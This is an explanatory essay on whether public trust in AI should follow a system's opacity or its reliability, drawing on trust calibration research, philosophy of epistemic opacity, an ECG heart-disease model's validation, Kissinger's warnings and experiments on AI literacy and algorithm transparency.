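# Should public trust in AI follow its opacity or its reliability?

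## What do trust, opacity and reliability mean for an AI system?

Public trust in artificial intelligence (AI) is the attitude that ordinary people hold, when they depend on an AI system's results, towards the system and the company, hospital or public body that runs it. Much of the disagreement about it among psychologists, engineers and philosophers concerns opacity, the degree to which people cannot follow how a system reaches its output. Most current AI systems learn their behaviour from large collections of examples instead of rules written by a programmer, and even their makers often cannot explain a particular answer. Some writers expect opacity to raise public trust, because people defer to a machine they cannot question. Others hold that trust should depend on how often a system is right and on whether anyone can check.

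### A diagnosis that nobody can follow

An electrocardiogram (ECG) records the heart's electrical activity. It is cheap and widely available, but it does not show the valves or the thickness of the heart's walls. Those require an echocardiogram, an ultrasound scan, and who gets one depends on cost, access and referral habits. EchoNext-Mini, a publicly released AI model, uses ten seconds of ECG signal, the patient's age and sex and a few standard measurements to estimate the probability of structural heart disease, meaning disease of the valves, walls or chambers. *Artificial intelligence in valvular heart disease*, a review of the field, says such models detect patterns in the waveform that human readers cannot perceive. If the estimate is high and the doctor recommends a scan, neither doctor nor patient can find the feature of the ECG that produced the estimate.

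The doctor can, however, look up the model's past performance. In *Transportability of an artificial intelligence electrocardiography model for structural heart disease*, Otabor, Hassan and colleagues (2026) ran it on 45,878 patients from a hospital that had no part in its training and compared the scores with later echocardiograms. Given one random patient with structural disease and one without, the model scored the patient with the disease higher about 79 times in 100, compared with 50 expected by chance. The figure was 82 for test patients from its home hospital. It also varied by condition, from 84 for a weak right ventricle to 68 for a thickened left ventricular wall.

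The model's probabilities for single conditions were far off as estimates of risk. Its average probability for aortic stenosis, a narrowed heart valve, was 40%, but 5% of the patients had it. Otabor and colleagues conclude that these outputs can rank patients but need correction before anyone uses them as risks, and that a simple adjustment from the published training data removes most of the error. In a letter, *The ECG–echocardiography interval in EchoNext-Mini validation*, Isleyen and Bulut (2026) point out that every patient in the comparison already had a referral for a scan, so it remains unclear how the results should guide the model's use on other people.

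### Trust, reliance and trustworthiness

Whether the patient should trust the score depends on what trust is. *Trust in automation* (Lee and See, 2004), written by two engineers with cockpits, ships and factories in mind, gives the standard definition in research on automation. Trust is "the attitude that an agent will help achieve an individual's goals" when the situation involves uncertainty and vulnerability. The agent may be a person or a machine. If the patient has already had her echocardiogram, the uncertainty is gone and she doesn't need to trust the ECG score. If a wrong score couldn't harm her, she isn't vulnerable and has little need for trust.

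The goals in the definition are the patient's. She wants to stay well, and a correct warning helps only if something useful follows from it. *Emerging Artificial Intelligence Tools*, a 2026 review of AI screening for heart disease, reports that trials found more early detection but no reduction in deaths or in hospital admissions for heart failure. On that evidence, she could reasonably trust such a system to find disease and withhold judgement on whether it will lengthen her life.

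Reliance is the behaviour of acting on a system's output. Lee and See distinguish it from trust by placing both in a chain in which beliefs shape attitudes, attitudes shape intentions, and intentions lead to behaviour if circumstances allow. Circumstances often prevent people from relying on a system they trust. An operator, for example, may trust an automatic controller but lack the time to switch it on. Reliance can also occur without trust, as when a hospital requires a doctor to order a scan if a model's score exceeds a threshold, whatever she thinks of the model.

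Writers on AI often confuse trust with reliance. *Calibrated Trust in Dealing with LLM Hallucinations* (Ryser, Allwein and Schlippe, 2025) cites a worldwide survey by the accounting firm KPMG and the University of Melbourne for the finding that 66% of employees "rely on" the output of language models without verifying it. A page later, it cites the same survey for the finding that 66% "trust" that output without checking. Only the wording about reliance is justified, because people skip checks not only when they trust the tool but also when they are in a hurry or the task does not matter much.

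Trustworthiness consists of the qualities of a system, and of the people who run it, that make trust in it deserved. In their diagram of appropriate trust, Lee and See equate trustworthiness with the automation's capability, though elsewhere they count a system's process and purpose, as well as its performance, among the grounds for trust. The broader reading is better for AI that the public uses. A clinic that used the model's uncorrected output to tell patients they had a 40% risk of aortic stenosis would be untrustworthy, even though the model ranks patients fairly well.

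### When trust fits the system

Trust in an AI system is calibrated when it matches the system's actual reliability. Overtrust is trust that exceeds what the system can do. Lee and See give the example of the cruise ship Royal Majesty, which ran aground in 1995 after its automated navigation system malfunctioned and the crew let it drift off course for 24 hours without stepping in. Undertrust is trust that falls short of what the system can do. Lee and See describe paper mill operators who rejected automated controllers and so lost much of the benefit. They called this "distrust", but Ryser and colleagues prefer "undertrust" for language models because it draws attention to missed opportunities.

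Trust has no natural unit, but for illustration we can measure it as the number of answers in 100 that a person expects to be right. If a system gets 80 right, someone who expects 95 overtrusts it by 15, and someone who expects 50 undertrusts it by 30. Trust is well calibrated when the expected number is close to the actual one. Statisticians also use "calibration" to mean the match between a model's stated probabilities and the observed frequencies. EchoNext-Mini's probabilities for aortic stenosis are badly calibrated in this statistical sense, but a doctor who knows this and uses them only to rank patients may still have well-calibrated trust in them.

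A person's trust can also change too little in response to differences in capability. Lee and See call this responsiveness resolution. Suppose three systems answer 60, 80 and 95 percent of questions correctly. A user who expects 78, 80 and 82 percent has poor resolution, because her trust rises by only 4 points while capability rises by 35, even though she is exactly calibrated on the middle system. Another user expects 50, 70 and 85 percent. He undertrusts every system by 10 points, but his resolution is excellent, and he will choose the most accurate system each time.

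Trust is specific when it attaches to a particular task and occasion rather than to the system as a whole. Suppose a language model, such as the one behind ChatGPT, gets 95 of 100 translations right but only 55 of 100 literature references, and a user asks for equal numbers of each. If she expects it to be right 75 times in 100 on both tasks, her expectation is correct on average but 20 points too low for translations and 20 too high for references. Her trust lacks functional specificity. Temporal specificity is the same idea applied to occasions. If an ECG model is right 90 times in 100 on clean recordings and 60 times in 100 on noisy ones, and one recording in ten is noisy, it is right 87 times in 100 overall. A doctor who expects that accuracy on every recording overtrusts the model by 27 points on the noisy ones.

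People vary their trust from case to case, though not always because the system's reliability varies. The survey by Ryser and colleagues collected accounts of ChatGPT use from 192 people, mostly in Germany and Switzerland. One respondent reported trusting it 100% where an error would be harmless and 70 to 80% where the answer had to be correct. Higher stakes make the user more vulnerable to errors, but they don't make ChatGPT less accurate, unless the important questions are also harder. The respondent's habit is a sensible way to decide how much to rely on the tool, but a confused way to estimate how often it is right.

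### Where opacity comes from

Jenna Burrell's 2016 article *How the machine 'thinks'* separates three sources of opacity in machine learning. The first is secrecy, when a company or government keeps the workings to itself. The second is lack of technical knowledge, since most people cannot read code or the mathematics behind it. The third is complexity, because even experts with access to every file may not see why a given input led to a given output. Disclosure can end secrecy, and education or an expert intermediary can make up for lack of knowledge, but none of these does much about complexity.

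Making an AI model public may do little to explain its outputs, as EchoNext-Mini shows. Its developers published the trained model and a set of 100,000 ECGs. Otabor and colleagues compared their own pipeline with the official one on a test set and found no difference in any of the twelve outputs. Being able to reproduce the outputs exactly still does not tell a cardiologist what in the waveform drove a patient's score.

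*On Epistemic Opacity in Computing and the Division of Labor* notes that Burrell's article does not define opacity itself, and treats her third kind as a variant of an idea from the philosopher of science Paul Humphreys. In *The philosophical novelty of computer simulation methods*, Humphreys (2008) called a process epistemically opaque to a person at a given time if the person does not then know all of its "epistemically relevant" elements, roughly those that bear on whether the result is justified. A process is therefore opaque to a particular person, and can stop being opaque when that person learns more. Opacity in this sense is also very common. The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *Computer Simulations in Science* (2013) observes that by this standard bookbinding is opaque to many of us.

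Humphreys therefore added a stronger notion, essential opacity. A process is essentially opaque to a person if that person's nature makes it impossible for them to know all its relevant elements. He argued that the computations in most simulations are too fast and too numerous for any person or group to reproduce or understand in practice. Neither more schooling nor a different human inspector would help. In *Explaining Epistemic Opacity*, Alvarado (2021) goes further, arguing that some opacity in machine learning does not arise from the observer's limits at all.

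Language models are opaque in all the ways Burrell describes. Developers of the leading commercial models keep the training data and the models themselves private, and although other developers publish theirs, few users could understand the files. On complexity, Schliesser (2026), in *On Humphreys opacity, Reverse Engineering, and Social Externalities of LLMs*, writes that neither users nor engineers can at present survey the steps behind an output in real time, and that it is far from obvious they could always do so afterwards. He adds that investigators use the flight recorder and the wreckage to trace the cause of an aircraft crash, but have no equivalent recorder for a language model.

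Whether language models are *essentially* opaque is harder to say. If every multiplication counts as a relevant element, they are, because no person could work through billions of them. If a much shorter account of the mechanism would be enough to justify an answer, it depends on whether researchers can find one, and Schliesser does not rule that out. In a comment on Schliesser's essay, Kenny Easwaran argued that relying on a human expert involves much the same opacity, because a patient cannot inspect the steps of her cardiologist's reasoning. Schliesser accepts this point. Another commenter replied that an auditor can at least question people afterwards. That is a real difference, although people's accounts of their own reasons are not always accurate.

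### Reliability, verifiability, fluency and sophistication

Reliability is how often a system gives correct or acceptable results on a stated kind of task under stated conditions. The claim "EchoNext-Mini is reliable" is therefore incomplete without a task and conditions. The system ranked pairs of patients correctly for aortic stenosis 86 times in 100 at its home hospital and 78 times in 100 at the other hospital.

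Verifiability is how fully and how easily someone can check an output or a claim about a system. The ECG model is opaque but verifiable, because an echocardiogram can show whether it was right in most cases. In practice, patients with high scores get the scan, but if doctors send those with low scores home, the cases the model misses stay hidden until someone falls ill. A model that forecast heart failure ten years ahead might be just as reliable, but nobody could confirm one of its forecasts for a decade.

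Fluency, meaning how smooth and confident an answer sounds, is not linked to correctness. Language models sometimes produce hallucinations, which are false statements that read as plausible. The standard example is a flawlessly formatted reference to a journal article that doesn't exist. The reference is fluent but unreliable, and a reader can check it in a minute.

Sophistication and reliability are different properties, though they are easy to confuse. A pocket calculator is simple and hardly ever errs. *Towards a Science of AI Agent Reliability* (2026) tested 15 far more sophisticated models as agents, meaning systems that carry out tasks over several steps, and found that two years of rapid gains in capability had brought only small gains in reliability. Even substantially more accurate models gave different results from one run to the next and did worse when the tester reworded a request.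 The study's definition of reliability includes consistency and predictability as well as how often a system succeeds. To see why consistency and predictability matter, suppose two agents each complete 80 of 100 tasks. One fails on the same 20 every time, so its users soon learn what not to give it. The other fails on a different 20 each time, so its users have to check every result.

### A prediction and a norm

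Whether public trust in AI should follow its opacity or its reliability involves two questions. The first is whether people trust a system more or less when they cannot follow how it works, which experiments and surveys can answer. The second is what trust ought to depend on, which no survey of what people do can settle alone. Kraus et al. (2019) mark this difference in *The more you know*, a study of trust in automated driving, when they describe calibrated trust as the optimal outcome "from a normative perspective". Even that norm has critics, since philosophers dispute whether anyone can properly trust an opaque system at all.

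If 1,000 patients received the same ECG score and only half were told how the model works, a difference in trust between the halves would help test whether trust depends on opacity. It would not show which half's trust was warranted, because both might expect the model to rank 95 of 100 pairs of patients correctly when it ranks 79 correctly.

Lee and See write that trust guides reliance when complexity makes a complete understanding of the automation impractical. This is a claim about how much trust affects behaviour when people don't fully understand a system. It leaves open whether opacity raises or lowers trust, though it is easily mistaken for a claim that it does one or the other. People will rely on weak systems that impress them if opacity raises their trust, and reject good ones if it lowers it. A patient ignores the model's track record whether she refuses a scan because nobody can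 explain the score or accepts it because a computer found what her doctor could not.

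## Why might people trust an AI more because they cannot follow it?

The prediction that opacity will raise trust is best known from the late writings of Henry Kissinger, US secretary of state in the 1970s. Psychologists have separately described several ways people come to trust what they cannot follow, mostly while studying other subjects than AI.

### Kissinger's warning

In *How the Enlightenment Ends* (2018), Kissinger describes hearing a talk about a program that had taught itself the board game Go by playing against itself. He wondered whether humanity might go the way of the Incas, who found Spanish culture incomprehensible and awe-inspiring. He also worried that AI systems would reach their goals but be unable to explain their conclusions. People who responded by "merely accepting the results" would risk losing a capacity he thought essential to human thinking.

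He made a more direct prediction about trust five years later, in *ChatGPT Heralds an Intellectual Revolution*, a Wall Street Journal essay written with Eric Schmidt, a former chief executive of Google, and Daniel Huttenlocher, a computing dean at the Massachusetts Institute of Technology. They write that an "unknowable and apparently omniscient instrument" may set off a revival of "mystic religiosity". They add that whole populations have obeyed authorities whose reasoning was inaccessible to them, most recently under the ideologies of the 20th century.

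The same essay predicts "unquestioning acceptance" of whatever ChatGPT produces, but the qualities the three men say encourage it are speed, articulate prose and command of many subjects, rather than opacity. A reader could accept this account and still doubt that ChatGPT's hidden workings help it impress people.

*Genesis*, a 2024 book by Kissinger, Craig Mundie and Schmidt, treats opacity as the cause of deference to AI. According to Publishers Weekly's review, the book warns that people who cannot follow an AI's reasoning may go back to "a premodern acceptance of unexplained authority". DigFin's reviewer writes that people who defer to machines without question would be granting them a "mandate of heaven", like the divine right of kings.

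Kissinger, Schmidt and Huttenlocher mean most of this as a warning. In their 2023 essay, they ask whether people can learn quickly enough "to challenge rather than obey". Towards the end, they write that trust in AI requires better accuracy and safety, closer alignment with human goals and accountability for the people in charge. Even then, they think the public will need simple ways to challenge what the systems produce.

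Their 2021 book, *The Age of AI*, is harder to classify. Marc Rotenberg, in *Artificial Intelligence and Galileo's Telescope*, a review for Issues in Science and Technology, complains that it lacks Kissinger's earlier alarm. On his reading, the book tells people to accept an AI's refusal of credit or of a job interview without an explanation. Rotenberg is a hostile reader, but he also reports that the book proposes licensing to confirm that AI systems are proficient, and that it calls failing to use an AI that outperforms people potentially "perverse or even negligent". If so, the book argues for accepting AI because it performs well, and treats opacity as an acceptable drawback.

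Kissinger also left room for other outcomes. In the Council on Foreign Relations' *Malcolm and Carolyn Wiener Annual Lecture on Science and Technology*, he said people would have to make sense of extraordinary results without knowing how they came about, and might do so religiously, mystically "or in some other manner". Santiago Ramos, an editor at the online magazine Wisdom of Crowds, is more definite. He expects that once "Trust the experts" becomes "Trust the machine", leaders may consult AI as ancient kings consulted oracles, and that someone will eventually argue that the people should no longer rule.

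The evidence behind these forecasts is thin, as the Publishers Weekly reviewer says of *Genesis*. The historical examples don't settle the matter either. According to Michigan Public's *6 unsettling thoughts Google's former CEO has about artificial intelligence* (2025), the book describes the Aztecs, who seem to have misjudged who the Spanish conquistadors were when they arrived in 1519. But the conquistadors were powerful as well as baffling, so neither the Inca nor the Aztec example shows whether people would be in awe of a stranger who was merely baffling.

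### The Oracle Paradox

In *The Oracle Paradox*, a 2026 column for Psychology Today, Jeff DeGraff argues that a highly rational system can bring back the conditions for mysticism if it has great authority and few people can understand it. His examples are machines that recommend who should get a loan, which patient to treat first or which military target is the most dangerous. Even when the recommendation is demonstrably correct, it resembles a prophecy to someone who cannot follow the reasoning.

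DeGraff writes that when causes become unclear, people drift towards "blind trust or conspiracy", which suggests that opacity would raise some people's trust and lower others'. Suppose 100 people expect a system they understand to be right 70 times in 100. The system then becomes opaque, and half of them now expect 95 right answers while the other half expect 45. The average is still 70, so a survey that reported only the average would show no effect of opacity, although all 100 people had changed their minds. To test DeGraff's claim, researchers would have to measure how far apart people's answers are.

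### Awe and the guru effect

Kissinger and DeGraff both attribute this trust to awe. A person sees a result she could not have produced and cannot explain, so she treats it as a kind of magic and stops asking how it could go wrong. If this is right, teaching people how a system works should lower their trust in it even when its accuracy stays the same, and people who know a lot about AI should be harder to impress. Stephanie Tully, Chiara Longoni and Gil Appel have looked for the second pattern in data on who sees AI as magical. However, people can be awed by something without trusting it, as an audience may be by a stage magician.

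Obscurity could also add to someone's authority. In *The Guru Effect*, the cognitive scientist Sperber (2010) observes that readers of certain admired intellectuals often "judge profound what they have failed to grasp". We normally blame the writer when a passage makes no sense, but if we already believe the writer is brilliant, we are more likely to blame ourselves and conclude that the passage must be deep. Sperber argues that this admiration can then build on itself as it spreads. If ten people praise a book that none of them understood, an eleventh may count ten favourable judgements, although nobody has made an informed one, and her own praise makes the book look still better to a twelfth.

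Sperber's gurus say obscure things, whereas a language model usually writes clear prose through an obscure process. The guru effect therefore applies best when readers can't follow the output itself, as might happen with a long technical proof. It also requires the source to have a reputation already. Researchers could test this by giving people the same financial advice in plain or tangled wording and attributing it to either a celebrated AI or an unknown one. Sperber's account implies that the tangled version will seem wiser when it comes from the celebrated AI. If people prefer the plain version whichever AI it is attributed to, the guru effect has little to do with trust in chatbots.

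### Machines that seem to have no motive

A woman who suspects that her bank's loan officer is prejudiced may prefer a computer's decision, since a computer has nothing against her. In their essay on ChatGPT, Kissinger, Schmidt and Huttenlocher note that the system has, on its face, "no discernible motive or bias" and that its answers have no identifiable author. We usually discount advice when we can see what the adviser stands to gain. If a system's workings are hidden, we see no reason to discount its answers and can easily conclude that there is none.

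An AI that seems neutral may still be biased. Rotenberg points to AI systems that reproduce past discrimination in hiring, housing, medical care and criminal sentencing. Users can also introduce bias themselves. *Talking to Ourselves Through a Smart Mirror* (2026), a preprint that has not passed peer review, argues that people turn to language models because they believe the models reduce human error, but bring their prior beliefs and ask leading questions. A tenant who asks a chatbot why her landlord is in the wrong has steered the answer, but may still think it is neutral.

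People can hold this belief even when the machine has no useful information. According to a commentary from The Gospel Coalition, a Christian organisation, asking an AI to reveal your destiny from your birthday "seems more rational" than asking a psychic. The source is anecdotal, but the example is a good one because a date of birth is no more useful to an AI than to a psychic for predicting the future.

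If people trust machines because they think machines are impartial, they should prefer a machine's judgment most where they fear prejudice, as with loans, and less where prejudice is hardly possible, as with weather forecasts. The preference should also shrink when they learn who built the system and how the company makes money from it. A bank that published a simple scoring formula would look at least as impartial as one that kept its formula secret, so opacity increases this kind of trust only by hiding evidence of bias.

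### Ignorance, dependence and trust

Psychological research on trust in government suggests that feeling ignorant can also push people towards authority. Shepherd and Kay's *On the Perpetuation of Ignorance* asks how people cope when they do not understand an important social issue such as energy, the environment or the economy. Steven Shepherd's doctoral thesis of the same title presents seven studies as evidence that people who feel ignorant about an issue feel more dependent on the government to handle it, that this dependence leads them to trust the government more, and that they then avoid information about the issue.

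The avoidance makes sense as a way to protect the trust. If you rely on someone to deal with a danger you cannot deal with yourself, it is unpleasant to discover that they cannot deal with it either. Shepherd's studies also examined the role of threat and motivation in the sequence, and he argues that the sequence discourages people from acting on the issues that most need action.

A patient might learn that a model has read her heart scan by a method far too complicated for her to understand. She might then feel dependent on the model, decide that it must be good, and not read the leaflet about its error rates. This would be worse than ordinary overtrust, because it would lead her to avoid the information that could correct her.

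However, a patient who cannot follow an AI model might come to trust her doctor more without trusting the model any more than before. Citizens have reasons to think that a government is supposed to look after them, and the equivalent in a hospital may be the doctor, or the regulator who approved the software.

In their review article *On Social Stability and Social Change*, Kay and Justin Friesen argue that people defend the systems they live under mainly when the system is under threat, when they depend on it, when they cannot escape it, and when they feel they have little control over their lives. This suggests a test for AI. A benefits claimant who has to let an agency's AI handle her case should trust it more than someone who can choose between five chatbots trusts any of them. If claimants trust the AI less because it was forced on them, the findings about government do not carry over.

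### Errors that nobody notices

Awe, guru effects and dependence all involve some failure to think critically. But opacity could also raise the trust of a careful person who counts the errors she sees. Suppose a language model gives her 100 answers, 20 of them wrong, and she knows enough to spot only 5 of the errors. She would put its accuracy at 95% when it is actually 80%, and so trust it too much.

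Kissinger, Schmidt and Huttenlocher, for example, asked ChatGPT for six references on Kissinger's thoughts about technology and received six plausible titles in plausible publications. One was a real title with the wrong date, and the model had made up the rest. Kissinger was unusually well placed to notice, but a student might have found nothing odd about the list.

People can sometimes discover an opaque model's errors, as when a later scan exposes the ECG model's mistakes. But visible workings can let them catch a mistake before it has consequences. A loan officer who can see that a model has treated a yearly salary as a monthly one can correct the error the same day. Otherwise, she may not find out until the borrower stops paying.

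To test whether people trust an AI more because they don't notice its errors, researchers could give two groups the same system and tell only one group, after each answer, whether the answer was right. If this explanation is correct, the uninformed group should trust the system more, and the gap should be wide for a poor system and close to zero for an excellent one. If awe at the system's mystery increases trust, people who feel that awe should trust the system more than people who understand it, even when both groups know exactly how often it errs.

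### Does opacity cause the trust?

A simpler explanation for trust in opaque machines is that they are useful. Herbert Lin compares chatbots to fortune-tellers in *What palm readers and chatbots have in common*, a 2026 essay for The New York Times, and says they seem wise because of "fluency, confidence and frequent usefulness". People can observe all of these without wondering how the program works. As AI systems have become more capable, they have also become harder to follow, so trust and opacity could rise together even if neither affected the other. Modern cars are more dependable than those of the 1960s and much harder for their owners to repair, but few people would say that drivers trust them because of that difficulty.

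It is also possible that opacity matters only when a system is already impressive. "Unknowable and apparently omniscient" suggests this, and so does DeGraff's description of systems that have great authority and are hard to understand. The table uses invented numbers to show how the three possibilities differ. Each figure is how many answers in 100 an average user expects to be right.

| If this is true | Weak system, workings shown | Weak system, workings hidden | Strong system, workings shown | Strong system, workings hidden |
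|---|---|---|---|---|
| Opacity raises trust in any system | 50 | 60 | 80 | 90 |
| Only capability raises trust | 50 | 50 | 80 | 80 |
| Opacity raises trust in impressive systems | 50 | 50 | 80 | 90 |

To test whether opacity itself raises trust, researchers need to compare hidden and visible workings at the same level of performance. If they compare a weak system whose workings are visible with a strong one whose workings are hidden, they will find more trust in the strong one but won't learn whether opacity contributed. Even with performance held equal, an experiment that uses a mediocre system could miss an effect that appears only with a very impressive one. A positive result would also leave open why the effect occurs. Some users might take opacity as a sign of reliability, reasoning that the best systems tend to be complicated.

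The most plausible reading of Kissinger and his co-authors is that opacity adds to the trust an AI has already earned by being capable. This reading is probably also the most worrying, because it implies that people will question an AI's answers least when it is capable enough for them to hand it important decisions.

### Should AI stay opaque to protect trust?

Even if opacity did raise trust, that would be a reason for companies to keep their systems opaque only if the trust were worth having. Čvokić (2025), in *The Unintended Consequences of Algorithmic Transparency on Trust*, defends a cautious version of this policy, which he calls "trust-preserving opacity". He thinks that detailed explanations overwhelm people, who become anxious or give up, and that limiting what users are told can preserve the trust that a good system deserves. His argument does not depend on people being in awe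 of the system.

Čvokić supports this with a computer simulation of users (100 by default), each with a limit on how complex an explanation they can handle. An explanation above that limit lowers a user's trust, and a moderately complex one raises it. When explanations were too complex for about 70% of users, about 60% ended with less trust than they started with. When explanations were too complex for only 30%, 80% of users stayed above their starting level.

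Čvokić built the drop in trust into the simulation's rules, so the simulation can show what would follow if overload reduced trust, but not whether it does so in real people. He calls for experiments to find out. The settings he lists also do not include how often the system is right, so we cannot judge from the results whether the remaining trust is deserved.

His proposal is milder than its name suggests, since much of it is just good explanation. He argues that opacity is justified only if the system is trustworthy on independent grounds, strong accountability operates in the background, and users can get more detail on request. In practice, he would give ordinary users the two or three main factors behind a decision, with a fuller account if they ask, and give experts and regulators complete technical documentation. He also warns of "opacity laundering", in which a company conceals a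 fault while claiming to spare its users confusion.

The main objection to keeping AI opaque for the sake of trust is that trust preserved by hiding errors is overtrust. Suppose a system is right 80 times in 100, but its users have noticed few of its mistakes and expect it to be right 92 times. If the company publishes the error rate and users now expect 80, their trust has fallen by 12 points, which is an improvement because it now matches the system's accuracy. Now suppose users correctly expect 80, but a 60-page technical file confuses them so much that they expect 65. Replacing the file with a one-page summary that brings them back to 80 restores justified trust.

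Čvokić does not always distinguish these cases. He gives the decline in public trust in Google's flu-prediction algorithm after its limitations became known as one example of transparency backfiring. If the algorithm was worse than people had believed, they were right to trust it less.

Withholding details about an AI system can protect deserved trust or sustain overtrust, depending on how reliable the system is. Somebody has to measure that reliability, and the company is a poor judge because it benefits from the trust either way. Offering users more detail on request may not help much, since Shepherd and Kay's findings suggest that the people who feel most dependent on a system will be the least inclined to ask. Under Čvokić's conditions, most of the work therefore falls to independent auditors, who would need full access to the system that its users see only in summary.

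## Do people trust an AI more when its workings are hidden?

Čvokić's simulation assumed that people's trust falls when they are given explanations they cannot handle. Some researchers have studied real people by measuring how much they know about AI and checking whether those who know less are keener on it. Others have run experiments that give everyone the same advice, explain its source to only some of them, and compare how closely each group follows it. The experiments are better evidence about cause and effect, because people who know little about AI may differ from experts in many other ways. However, most of the experiments measure reliance, meaning whether people follow the advice, so trust has to be inferred.

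### People who know less about AI are keener to use it

In *Lower Artificial Intelligence Literacy Predicts Greater AI Receptivity*, Tully, Longoni and Appel (2025) asked 36 senior executives at a European insurance company which customers they would target with new AI products. All 36 chose customers who knew more about AI. But the paper's seven studies mostly showed that people who knew less about AI were more receptive to it.

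One study by Tully and colleagues compared 27 countries. They measured knowledge of AI with an index of "talent" that combines the number of people in AI jobs, programming activity and relevant coursework. They measured willingness to use AI by averaging four questions from a 2021 Ipsos poll, including whether AI products make life easier and whether respondents trust companies that use AI as much as other companies. Average agreement ranged from 37% to 80%. If one country had twice the talent score of another, its agreement was about 6 percentage points lower on average (B = −8.80 for each one-unit rise in the natural logarithm of the score).

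Richer countries have more AI specialists, and people there may be warier of AI for unrelated reasons. Adjusting for the United Nations' Human Development Index, which combines income, schooling and life expectancy, shrank the coefficient to −5.27, or about 3.6 points for a doubling. The link remained statistically significant, but 27 countries is a small sample, and a country with many AI engineers may still have a public that knows little about AI.

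In the other six studies, Tully and colleagues gave individuals a multiple-choice test. Among 234 undergraduates, those with lower scores were more willing to let a chatbot help write their assignments. The difference was modest, with willingness falling by half a point on a five-point scale for every ten more correct answers out of 25. Among 401 online workers, those with lower scores reported using AI tools more often in the previous six months, even after the researchers adjusted for general knowledge, readiness to adopt new technology and desire for independence.

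### Magic and awe

Tully and colleagues think people who know less about AI are more willing to use it because it seems magical to them. Someone who has never heard of pattern matching may think a program needs a sense of humour to judge a joke, and be amazed that it has one. In a representative sample of 1,006 Americans, people who knew less about AI were more likely to agree with statements such as "Artificial intelligence seems like wizardry". They were also more willing to have an AI, instead of a human, do jobs such as inventing a recipe or planning a date.

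The researchers used mediation analysis, which estimates how much of the link between two things is explained by a third. In the American sample, each extra correct answer lowered the preference for AI by 0.10 points, and the sense of magic accounted for a fairly small part of that, between 0.01 and 0.03 points. In a separate sample of 1,000 people, the link was smaller, and a sense of magic leading to awe could account for most of it. Neither analysis can rule out that people who already liked AI were more willing to call it magical.

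Tully and colleagues also tested the explanation by changing the task. They randomly assigned 1,006 people to consider either ten tasks that seem to need human qualities or ten from the same fields that do not. In news, for example, one group considered writing an opinionated editorial and the other considered checking sources. For the human-seeming tasks, people who answered five more of the 17 questions correctly had, on average, a preference for AI that was 0.6 points lower on a seven-point scale. For the other tasks, the same difference in correct answers was associated with a preference 0.4 points higher.

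This reversal is evidence against the view that opacity alone attracts people. Participants who knew little about AI presumably understood how it checks sources no better than how it writes editorials, yet they were keener than the experts only on having it write editorials. Amazement at a machine doing something human fits the pattern better. But at an average level of knowledge, people's preference for AI was 1.17 points lower for the human-seeming tasks than for the others, so low knowledge seems to have made people less reluctant to hand those tasks over without making them the tasks people most wanted AI to do.

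### Wanting AI without trusting it

Humphreys pointed out that a process is opaque to a particular person, so how opaque an AI is depends partly on what that person knows. Tully and colleagues measured what people already knew about AI, but they did not hide or reveal the workings of any system. They acknowledge that nobody yet knows whether teaching people about AI would make them less keen on it.

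The studies also measured willingness to use AI much more than trust. The country pattern did hold for the question about trusting companies that use AI, at least before any adjustment for development. In the sample of 1,000, however, people who knew less about AI rated it less capable and feared its effect on humanity more. In a follow-up to another of the studies, people who knew less also rated it less ethical. These views hardly amount to trust in Lee and See's sense. A student who thinks AI is rather weak and possibly dangerous may still be happy to let it write her essay, just because she finds essays tedious.

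Guidi, Reina and colleagues (2025), in *The Influence of Framing, Domain and Task Type on Trust in AI*, had 280 Italians imagine using AI systems in medicine, insurance and personal relationships, and asked them directly about trust. Participants who scored higher on awareness of AI trusted the systems slightly less, which is the direction the magic account predicts. The coefficient (−0.15) was less than a third the size of the one for general attitude to AI (0.50), so awareness looks like a minor influence on trust at most.

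### The same advice from a simple method and a complicated one

Comparing people with different levels of knowledge cannot show what happens when the same person learns how a system works. Haubitz, Lehmann and colleagues came closer in *The Risk of Algorithm Transparency* (2021) by keeping the advice identical and changing only the description of its source. Their discussion paper became a 2022 journal article with Lehmann as first author.

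The first participants were students on an operations management course. About 94% said they would like an algorithm's advice on a managerial task, and about 95% wanted to know how such an algorithm worked. The students then had to choose which spare parts to stock without exceeding a weight limit. The algorithm ranked the parts by value per unit of weight and selected them in that order until it reached the limit. This method always gave the best possible selection in this exercise, but students who read how it worked followed its advice less often than students who did not.

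In the main experiment, 509 online workers saw ten past sales figures for each of ten products and forecast the next figure. They then saw an algorithm's forecast and could revise their own. One group learned nothing about the algorithm. Another learned that it took the average of the ten past figures. The rest learned that it was a neural network, a program that learns patterns from examples, and received the calculations needed to reproduce its forecasts. All participants saw the same sales figures and the same algorithm forecasts.

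Haubitz and colleagues measured reliance as the weight on advice:

weight on advice = (initial forecast − final forecast) ÷ (initial forecast − algorithm's forecast)

A participant who forecasts 900, sees advice of 1,000 and settles on 950 has moved halfway toward the advice, so the weight given to the advice is 50%.

| What participants learned about the algorithm | Weight on its advice | Self-rated understanding (1 to 7) | Average error of final forecasts |
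|---|---|---|---|
| Nothing | 49.3% | 3.65 | 111 |
| It takes an average | 36.5% | 6.36 | 135 |
| It is a neural network, with calculations | 55.6% | 4.64 | 107 |

Hiding the method raised reliance by about 13 points when the method was an average and lowered it by about 6 points when it was a neural network. Both differences were statistically significant. People who learned that the method was an average were disappointed, and they discounted its advice because they could have used the method themselves. This made their forecasts less accurate, since the algorithm's own forecasts had an error of only 66 and an average is the best forecast for sales that vary randomly around a steady level.

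The researchers also asked the two informed groups whether the method was complex enough for the job. The more participants thought it too simple, the less weight they gave its advice. Thinking it too complicated made no significant difference. Participants who knew nothing about the algorithm presumably assumed it was more sophisticated than an average, and kept that assumption because its workings were hidden.

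The neural network result counts against the general claim that opacity raises trust, since explaining the more complicated method increased reliance on it. But the result does not show that people relied on the method more because they understood it. Participants rated their understanding of the neural network well below how other participants rated their understanding of the average, yet they followed the neural network much more. Perhaps they were impressed to learn that the method was sophisticated. Including a group who learned only that the advice came from a neural network, without the calculations, would have helped to separate the two explanations.

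Many AI systems that the public uses contain neural networks far larger than this one, but explaining them could still reduce trust, depending on the description. "It predicts the next word" is a fair short account of how a language model produces text, and it may sound as disappointing as an average. An account of the billions of numbers involved in each prediction would probably impress people more, though it describes the same system and gives no more information about how often the system is right.

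### How much explanation is enough?

The earlier experiments that Haubitz and colleagues review had mixed results. Music listeners had more confidence in recommendations from systems that seemed transparent. Users of an art recommender accepted more of its suggestions when they saw the reasons for them, but they did not trust the system more. When researchers explained how a program guessed people's moods from their writing, people thought the program was less accurate.

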